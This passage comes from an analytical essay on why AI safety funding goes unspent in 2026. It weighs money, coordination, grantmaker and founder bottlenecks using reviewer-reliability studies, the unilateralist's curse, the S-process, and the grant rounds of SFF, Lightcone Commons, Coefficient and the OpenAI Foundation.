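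FutureSearch also estimated what a donation would change by forecasting whether somebody outside each project would take a costly, public action based on the project's work by the end of 2028. It put the chance that two official government proceedings would cite journalism supported by Tarbell, the AI journalism group, at 78% with no donation and 81% with a donation of $171,000. But governments often use work without citing it, so this measure could miss much of the benefit. FutureSearch sells the forecasting tool, and its AI did not contact the applicants.

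### How far reviewers agree

Research on science funding gives a better idea of how accurate refusals are. The main analysis in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) used 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. When an application's score came from a single review, differences between the applications accounted for an estimated 18% to 29% of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences between reviewers or chance.

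Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

At the Research Council of Norway, *r* was 0.23 and applications averaged about 3.5 reviewers, which gives a reliability of about 0.5. The four funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability.

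Suppose two panels, each with a reliability of 0.5, choose the best 60 of the same 800 applications. If the scores follow a bell curve, the panels will agree on only about 17 of the 60. Each will also miss about 34 of the 60 that a very large panel would choose. A funder using such a panel would therefore reject many of the strongest applicants even if it were careful and unbiased.

Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of that gap, because when few applications pass, two reviewers will often reject the same one. Still, the gap suggests that most rejections of weak projects are sound and that most mistakes happen among the top-scoring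 applications.

By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union programme, reports high agreement among reviewers. But reviewers can give similar scores and still be poor at ranking applications. Among the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers and the lowest reliability, because its applications all received fairly similar scores.

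Using more expert reviewers may not reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among specially chosen experts than among other reviewers, perhaps because experts notice more to argue about. Reviewers responsible for studying an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from individual reviewers' habits, so replacing the harshest reviewers would change little.

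These numbers don't apply exactly to AI safety. Grantmakers in this field often talk to applicants and check references, which should make them more accurate than people who only score a written proposal. But they judge newer kinds of work, often without fixed criteria, and one person's opinion can decide a grant. Their reliability could easily be as low as the Norwegian funders'. Even if they agreed perfectly, they might share a mistaken idea of what will reduce the risk from AI.

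### Applicants who just miss

Researchers can also compare applicants who scored just above a funder's cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be similar at first, so later differences probably come from the grant.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* compared junior scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won one. A near miss increased the chance that a scientist would permanently leave the agency's grant system by more than 10 percentage points. But those who stayed went on to do better than the narrow winners. This may be because rejection drives out less determined people, which makes the remaining group look better, though the researchers thought this explained only part of the difference.

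The result suggests that the cut-off was poor at separating promising scientists from the rest, and that a refusal can lead some people to leave a field. The share who leave could be larger in AI safety, because an independent researcher without a grant may have no salary, while many scientists have a university post and can apply again.

No AI safety funder seems to have published a similar follow-up of the people it refused. The LTFF might be able to do one from its records, because it raised its minimum score for funding in November 2022. It could compare the later work of applicants funded before the change with that of applicants who had the same scores but were refused after it. This would be better evidence than anything now available, though the groups would be small and someone would have to judge the value of their work.

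### Harmful projects and the most optimistic funder

A harmful project is more likely to get funded when funders decide separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want to do good and can each act without the others' consent. Each estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if it looks positive. If the action is harmful, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough for it to happen. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting and as a reminder of home, when many others could have done so and had not.

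In their model, each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Take a project with a true value of −1. A funder will think it worthwhile if the error is greater than 1, which happens with probability *p* = 0.16. With *N* independent funders, the chance that at least one pays is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

or 16% with one funder, 40% with three and 89% with thirteen, the number in Manifund's table.

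But a single funder will also refuse some good projects. Suppose there are 80 projects worth +1 and 20 worth −1, and a funder underestimates a good project badly enough to refuse it 16% of the time too. The table compares several ways of deciding which projects to fund. In the last column, the harmful projects are three times as damaging but no easier to recognise.

| Who must approve | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Net value | Net value if harm is tripled |
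|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 67 | 3 | 64 | 58 |
| Any one of three | 80 | 8 | 72 | 55 |
| At least two of three | 75 | 1 | 73 | 71 |
| All three | 48 | 0 | 48 | 47 |
| Any one of thirteen | 80 | 18 | 62 | 26 |

When harmful projects do moderate harm, three independent funders do better than one, because the extra good projects they fund outweigh the extra harmful ones. When the harm is severe, three funders do slightly worse. Giving every funder a veto is the worst rule when harm is moderate, since one pessimist can then stop a good project. Bostrom and colleagues call this reverse problem spoiling. A field where one cautious funder holds most of the money has a similar weakness, because nobody else can afford to fund the good projects it mistakenly rejects.

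They suggest that funders could remedy this by sharing their reasons, accepting a majority vote, or each raising their own bar, which doesn't require them to talk to each other. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but when four people can each act, each should wait for an estimate above 1.

One objection is that many valuable things began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They admit that their principle might not have improved history on the whole, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that admission against them.

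Whether refused AI safety projects are worth funding depends largely on how many of them are harmful. Zhang wrote that the main reason for refusals was that the expected results didn't justify the cost. An optimistic funder who supports one of those projects usually loses only the grant. The Manifold commenter compared two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. If one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding them all does 600 units of net good. If two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. The commenter thought the first case was more realistic, which is easier to believe for small research grants than for political campaigns.

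### Proposals written to please funders

Money can also attract bad projects that would not otherwise exist. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, written earlier, when funding seemed plentiful, warned that a funder with no selection process would get many requests for pointless grants. One commenter was more worried about sincere applicants, arguing that because nobody knows exactly what good alignment research looks like, people will learn to produce whatever impresses funders if a lot of money is available.

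Another commenter replied that scarce money makes this worse, because applicants learn from each refusal to guess what funders want, and funders refuse more applicants when they have less to spend. Both commenters could be right, because plentiful money draws in new people with weaker motives, while scarce money puts pressure on people already in the field.

One researcher described feeling that pressure. They thought textbooks, courses and mentoring might matter more than their own research, but avoided large projects of that kind because funders and employers would judge them by their research. Funders never received a proposal for such a project, so it can't appear in any count of unfunded projects.

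Others in the discussion wanted funders to give more money with less checking, expecting mediocre work to be ignored. One critic doubted this, because researchers have no reliable measure of good alignment work and often rely on endorsements from prominent people, which applicants can learn to collect. Asking applicants to take a pay cut might discourage people who mainly want the money, but it would also exclude those who can't afford one.

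## Tests of the rival explanations: shared funding platforms and a rise in money

During 2026 several AI safety funders began to work from shared pools of applications, and donors made far more money available. The rival explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of each change, so the results are some evidence about which explanation is right.

| If the limit is | When funders share applications | When more money arrives |
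|---|---|---|
| Money | Total spending barely changes | Funders soon spend it on projects about as good as before |
| Coordination and information | Donors find projects they had missed, and give more | It waits, or goes to groups everyone already knows |
| Mandates | A project gains only if someone in the pool is free to fund it | It depends on what the new donors may and will support |
| Grantmakers | The same staff get through more applications, but still have a queue | It waits for staff, or leaves in larger grants |
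| Founders | Several funders want the same few projects | It waits, or pays for weaker projects |

Unspent money fits three of these rows, so on its own it isn't enough to distinguish between them. A bigger problem is that the platforms and the new donors arrived at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the earlier example of 100 good projects costing $100,000 each, suppose that funders working separately have time to investigate 50 projects, and that sharing applications lets them investigate 80 in the same time. The table shows how many projects get funded.

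| | Funders work separately | Funders share applications |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 30 | 30 |
| $20 million | 50 | 80 |

Of the 50 projects added in the rise from 30 to 80, money alone would have added 20, sharing alone would have added none, and the other 30 needed both. Someone who saw only the two totals could credit the whole rise to either the money or the platform. The field's recent history has rough examples of all four combinations of money and sharing, though they come from different years and different funders.

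### Sharing when money was short

In 2023, Nonlinear tried a shared application, the Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to many funders with one form. It received about 500 applications, which shows that people wanted such a form, but the count doesn't measure how much any of the funders gave.

Lightspeed Grants ran the same summer. Habryka explained in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* that the people who approved SFF's Speculation Grants could also spend their budgets on Lightspeed's applicants, so two groups of grantmakers could consider the same applications. Lightspeed had only $5 million for requests of about $150 million. More reviewers could have improved its choices, but they could not have made that money cover much more of the requests. This roughly matches the prediction in the top row of the table.

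At least eight donors, including four AI companies and philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, went further and pooled their money. Their AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Even with the money pooled, distributing most of it took about two years, 2024 and 2025, and the institute that ran the fund announced in the middle of this period that it was closing. Coefficient now sometimes commits that amount in a single grant.

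### The projects grantmaking.ai could not pay for

grantmaking.ai's first round, in July 2026, is the closest thing to a direct test of the information view, because most of the applications were public. Manifund gives the results. Of 581 applications, the site screened out 143, its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, averaging $30,303 each. That used up the whole $1 million.

At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round. If they needed the same average amount, paying for all of them would have cost

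58 × $30,303 = $1.76 million,

or about a tenth of 1% of what the field's main funders expect to give in 2026. Money was clearly the limit inside the round. It's much harder to believe that the field as a whole couldn't afford these projects.

The round's donor, Anton Makiievskyi, didn't think good applicants were short of funding. In the discussion under Brooks's announcement, a commenter with a full-time job asked for conditional pledges, which would take effect only if other donors promised enough for the commenter to quit. Makiievskyi replied that a good application would probably find one person willing to fund all of it. He wrote this on 6 July, before the reviewers had finished. He may also have a higher standard for a good application than they did, since an endorsement could mean only that one reviewer liked the idea.

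It would be most useful to know how many of the 58 found another donor once everyone could see them. If most did, the obstacle was probably that donors hadn't known about them. If they are still unfunded even though donors know about them, either the endorsements were weak or nobody with money had time to look into them. But the site asked applicants to report other funding only during the round, and Manifund's summary doesn't cover what happened to them afterward. Lightcone Commons also imported the site's applications, so some of the 58 may have received money there. Finding out how many have since been funded would take a few days of emails.

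In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the founders said they planned to continue making small grants, totalling about $1 million a month, if the first round went well. In a retrospective published on 14 August, they said they had many ideas but needed time to settle them. By 1 November they had announced no second round. The site had more endorsed projects than it could fund, and the larger donors it was built to attract had not visibly taken over the funding.

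### How the S-process divides the cost

SFF and Lightcone Commons both use the S-process, in which people state the order in which they would spend money and software works out who pays for what. Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, describes how it works there:

1. Applicants explain what they are doing, what they would do with money and who is involved, and add some practical details. Staff give each application one to five stars and run it through a detector for AI-written text.
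2. Each evaluator writes a funding order. For example, it might put project Alpha first until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for Beta, then fund both until Gamma looks equally good.
3. Each funder writes a similar order, which can include projects, evaluators or both. Putting an evaluator in the order means letting that person direct part of the budget.
4. When two funders want to support the same project or evaluator, the software splits the cost in proportion to their total budgets.
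5. Each funder sees which grants it would make and can change its order or budget. If one funder makes a change, the others may respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve.

Suppose one funder has a budget of $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. Both want to pay for the first $100,000, so they split it two to one. Only the second wants to pay for the other $50,000.

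| | First $100,000 | Next $50,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder with $10 million | $66,667 | $0 | $66,667 |
| Funder with $5 million | $33,333 | $50,000 | $83,333 |
| Project receives | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

If each had paid in full without knowing about the other, the project would have received $250,000, $100,000 more than either thought it should have. The software moves that $100,000 to the next projects on their lists. This is why Habryka tells evaluators to rank many more projects than their own budgets could cover.

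The process also removes the worst outcome of the waiting game, in which each funder expects the other to pay and the project gets nothing. Before the round closes, both can see that nobody has paid, and either can then fund the project.

But the richer funder still has a reason to cheat. If it leaves the project off its list, the other funder will pay the whole $150,000, and the richer one will save $66,667 without hurting the project. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* concedes that people can game the system somewhat, but argues that they can't do it without being obvious. Funders can simulate how they and others would split the cost of a grant, and by default all funders and evaluators can see the evaluators' funding orders. SFF has shut out people who tried to exploit the process. Tallinn used a blunter method in the first round, making $10 million conditional on other donors giving another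 $10 million.

The software can't coordinate funders who don't use it. Moskovitz takes part, but Coefficient, which advises him, is not on the list of first-round funders. One commenter pointed out that it would be odd for a Coefficient grant to count as matching money for Moskovitz's contribution on the platform, since both could come from the same fortune. Coefficient might also give less to a group that has just done well on Lightcone Commons.

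The platform can't change a funder's mandate either. Habryka lets each donor restrict the kinds of organisation they fund, so a campaign can be an evaluator's top choice and still get nothing from a foundation. No funder can veto another's grant, which helps. The platform also can't easily send money to some countries, including India and Russia.

Some funders share applications without using a shared platform. Astralis and Macroscopic normally look for projects themselves, and Manifund lists both as closed to applications. In the autumn, however, they ran a joint open call for a few weeks, seeking work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. They planned to spend about $10 million and promised final decisions within eight weeks, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026).

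### The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives twice what it expected

SFF expected its 2026 main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations. It expected the Freedom Track, one of the round's three tracks, to give $2 million to $4 million, but recommendations in that track came to $31.22 million.

| | 2025 | 2026 main round | Increase |
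|---|---|---|---|
| Total recommended | $34.33m | $63.13m | 84% |
| Number of grants | 88 | 115 | 31% |
| Average grant | $390,000 | $549,000 | 41% |

The arrival of a second rich donor is a simpler explanation for most of the rise than the information view offers. The total rose by $28.80 million over 2025, and Moskovitz, who was new to SFF, gave $29.03 million. Tallinn gave $34.10 million, almost exactly the 2025 total. A supporter of the information view could point out that donors gave more than twice the top of SFF's estimate after looking at a shared, ranked list, but it is unclear whether that estimate allowed for Moskovitz.

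The round does show that funders could distribute extra money quickly without hiring many new staff, since it used twelve part-time evaluators. If each had worked only the 30 hours SFF asks for, they would have directed about $175,000 an hour. Some worked much longer, but even if all had worked four times that long, they would have directed $44,000 an hour. That is more than twice the pace implied by Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million a year for a new grantmaker at Coefficient.

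That comparison makes SFF look better than it should, because the people who approve Speculation Grants had already filtered the applicants, SFF's staff handled the logistics, and the evaluators knew many of the groups. Nobody yet knows whether the extra grants were as good as the earlier ones. If the strongest version of the grantmaker view were right, much of Moskovitz's money would have been delayed, and it wasn't. A weaker version, in which rushed evaluators make worse choices, is still consistent with what happened.

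SFF's experience also counts somewhat against the founder view. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, then seeing an abundance in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many were outgrowing what SFF could support. In 2026 he thought the opportunities were much better again. He is one evaluator with his own priorities, and people who have learned what SFF likes will write applications that suit it. Still, good applicants seem to have become more common during the years when Coefficient complained that nobody was proposing the projects it wanted most.

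These are recommendations, not payments. SFF lowered the total by about $1.4 million in the first two weeks of October, and had already declined to forward some grants during its dispute over advocacy.

### Lightcone Commons' first round

Lightcone Commons also grew. When it launched in July, Habryka expected the first round to give $15 million to $25 million. In October one of its evaluators said it looked likely to reach about $50 million, and by 1 November the estimate on its site was about $45 million. Recommendations had been due around 23 October, but on 1 November it had not published a final total or a list of grantees. The only grant made public by then was $275,000 to the prediction site Manifold Markets, which announced it itself.

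The round roughly doubled between July and November. That could mean donors saw good applications and decided to give more, as the information view predicts. To check this, we would need to know who supplied the extra $20 million or so, but the site no longer shows what most funders are giving. The launch list does give some idea of where the first $24 million came from.

| First-round funders named in July | Amount | Share |
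|---|---|---|
| Tallinn and Moskovitz | $15m | 62% |
| Long-Term Future Fund and AI Risk Mitigation Fund | $4m | 16% |
| Two anonymous donors | $5m or more | 21% |
| Two smaller donors | $0.3m | 1% |

More than three-quarters of the money therefore already belonged to established AI safety donors and funds. Tallinn's $10 million might otherwise have gone through SFF, and the Long-Term Future Fund had to spend its remaining money in any case. The platform may have directed this money to better projects, but that isn't evidence that it brought idle money into the field. The information view describes people who want to give but don't know where. Only the anonymous donors could fit that description, and they may have been giving for years.

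Lightcone Commons may have eased the shortage of grantmakers more than the shortage of information. It had 15 evaluators by November, several of whom have other jobs and probably wouldn't join a large foundation. Their 2% fee on $45 million would be $900,000, an average of $60,000 each, though large donors pay lower rates and the Long-Term Future Fund pays none. That is good pay for a first round, which Habryka says takes at least 60 to 80 hours.

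In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a regrantor whom a private donor brought onto the platform expects to find good uses for significantly more than the amount allocated so far. This is limited evidence that there are more good projects than money, because people who choose grants rarely ask for smaller budgets. But regrantors elsewhere do tend to spend what they get. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that they used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget in the 2025 cycle.

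Habryka could separate the effect of sharing from the effect of money fairly easily. He hopes to run monthly rounds, so he could show evaluators a random half of the imported applications in one round and the other half in the next. If many more of the first half than of the second found funding within the first month, from any source, the difference would be due to sharing, because donors would have the same amount of money available for both halves. The drawback is that some applicants would be delayed by a month.

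### Has the new money been spent?

The answer depends heavily on the funder, and on whether a promise counts.

| Funder | Planned or promised | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1bn for catastrophic risks in 2026 | About $527m in public grants |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $815m promised | Nearly $200m paid by late September |
| Astralis | About $100m raised in 2026 | More than $60m raised by August; no total for grants |
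| Schmidt Sciences | Three AI safety calls, two with decisions due in summer | No awards announced by 1 November |
| BlueDot Impact | No target | $9.15m granted, nearly all of it in 2026 |

Coefficient's figure is the $287 million on its public lists plus three announced grants missing from them: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. The lists lag behind Coefficient's decisions, so the real total is probably much higher. Coefficient doesn't seem to be leaving most of its 2026 money unspent.

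Coefficient does seem to be making larger grants. Its public lists show 232 grants averaging $1.8 million in 2025, and 88 averaging $3.3 million so far in 2026. Including the three grants missing from the lists raises the 2026 average to $5.8 million. Some of the difference may disappear as Coefficient adds smaller grants to the lists. But if it lasts, it is better explained by a shortage of grantmakers or founders than by a shortage of money, since a funder with plenty of grantmakers and founders could have made more grants instead of larger ones.

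Coefficient appealed for grantmakers in May and again in September, but in mid-October its careers page listed no open jobs and directed possible founders to Project Tailwind. Coefficient may simply have been between hiring rounds. If not, the limit may be moving from a shortage of people to assess projects to a shortage of people to start them.

By late September, the OpenAI Foundation had approved agreements worth more than $750 million. It counts agreements, not payments, towards its goal of $1 billion in a year. It appears to have paid only a quarter of what it promised, but foundations usually pay large grants over several years. The AI safety part is harder to track without a published list of its AI resilience grants.

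The OpenAI Foundation has moved faster outside AI safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes a $50 million programme for community groups. The foundation launched the programme in September 2025, received nearly 3,000 applications, and awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups that December. It has since awarded the rest and promised another $50 million. So the foundation can run an open call and choose grantees within about three months. For AI safety, it has no open call and only three publicly named staff, though it was advertising 15 jobs across all its programmes in November.

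The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. By November, Schmidt had named no successor and had announced no awards from its three closed calls for proposals. If funders fill their posts by hiring from each other, the field gains no grantmakers, and a hire that helps one funder start making grants delays grants at another.

BlueDot is the main counterexample. It has made about 1,250 grants in 2026, averaging roughly $7,300, and Manifund counts only about one full-time person working on them. BlueDot uses short forms and makes decisions quickly. Small projects don't have to wait for scarce grantmakers if a funder accepts more mistakes, which is easier when each mistake costs little.

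### The Anthropic pledges

The effect of the largest sum has hardly been tested. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that $40 billion a year could depend on two stock market listings. Anthropic was still amending its prospectus in early November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, but had gone public by the time Chen published his questions on 26 November.

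Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Forbes estimated earlier in the year that each held just over 1.8% of the company. At the listing's valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledges would be worth about

7 × 0.018 × 0.8 × $1.5 trillion = $151 billion,

or roughly 80 times what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. New shares may have reduced the founders' stakes, the pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to other causes. Other employees have pledged shares as well, some of which Anthropic has promised to match.

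The limits on employees' shares don't end until spring 2027, so if little of this money reaches AI safety groups before then, that won't show that there are too few grantmakers or good projects. A better test is what donors do once they are free to give. If they put shares into donor-advised funds and leave them there, that would suggest that they lack advice, time or projects they like, though some might be saving for a year when the need is greater.

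Some of the money could disappear before it is given away. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated a 10% chance of a crash in the value of AI companies, and one person who answered Chen's question about such a crash would have guessed higher. Anyone who founds an organisation on the strength of these pledges risks losing promised funding, as FTX's grantees did.

The new money may be both most useful and hardest to spend in advocacy. Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 451* that institutions and billionaires were funding most of the obvious things, but that some partisan groups and candidates still needed small donors. Newly rich employees could help, as long as they keep some money out of foundations and donor-advised funds. But in *The Flood*, Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington. He expects donors either to give these groups more than they can use well,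 which could provoke a backlash, or to hold off altogether.

Anthropic's employees also can't give to every group seeking funding. Astralis accepts no donations from the staff of major AI companies, and a campaign to restrain those companies may not want shares in them, or may not be offered any.
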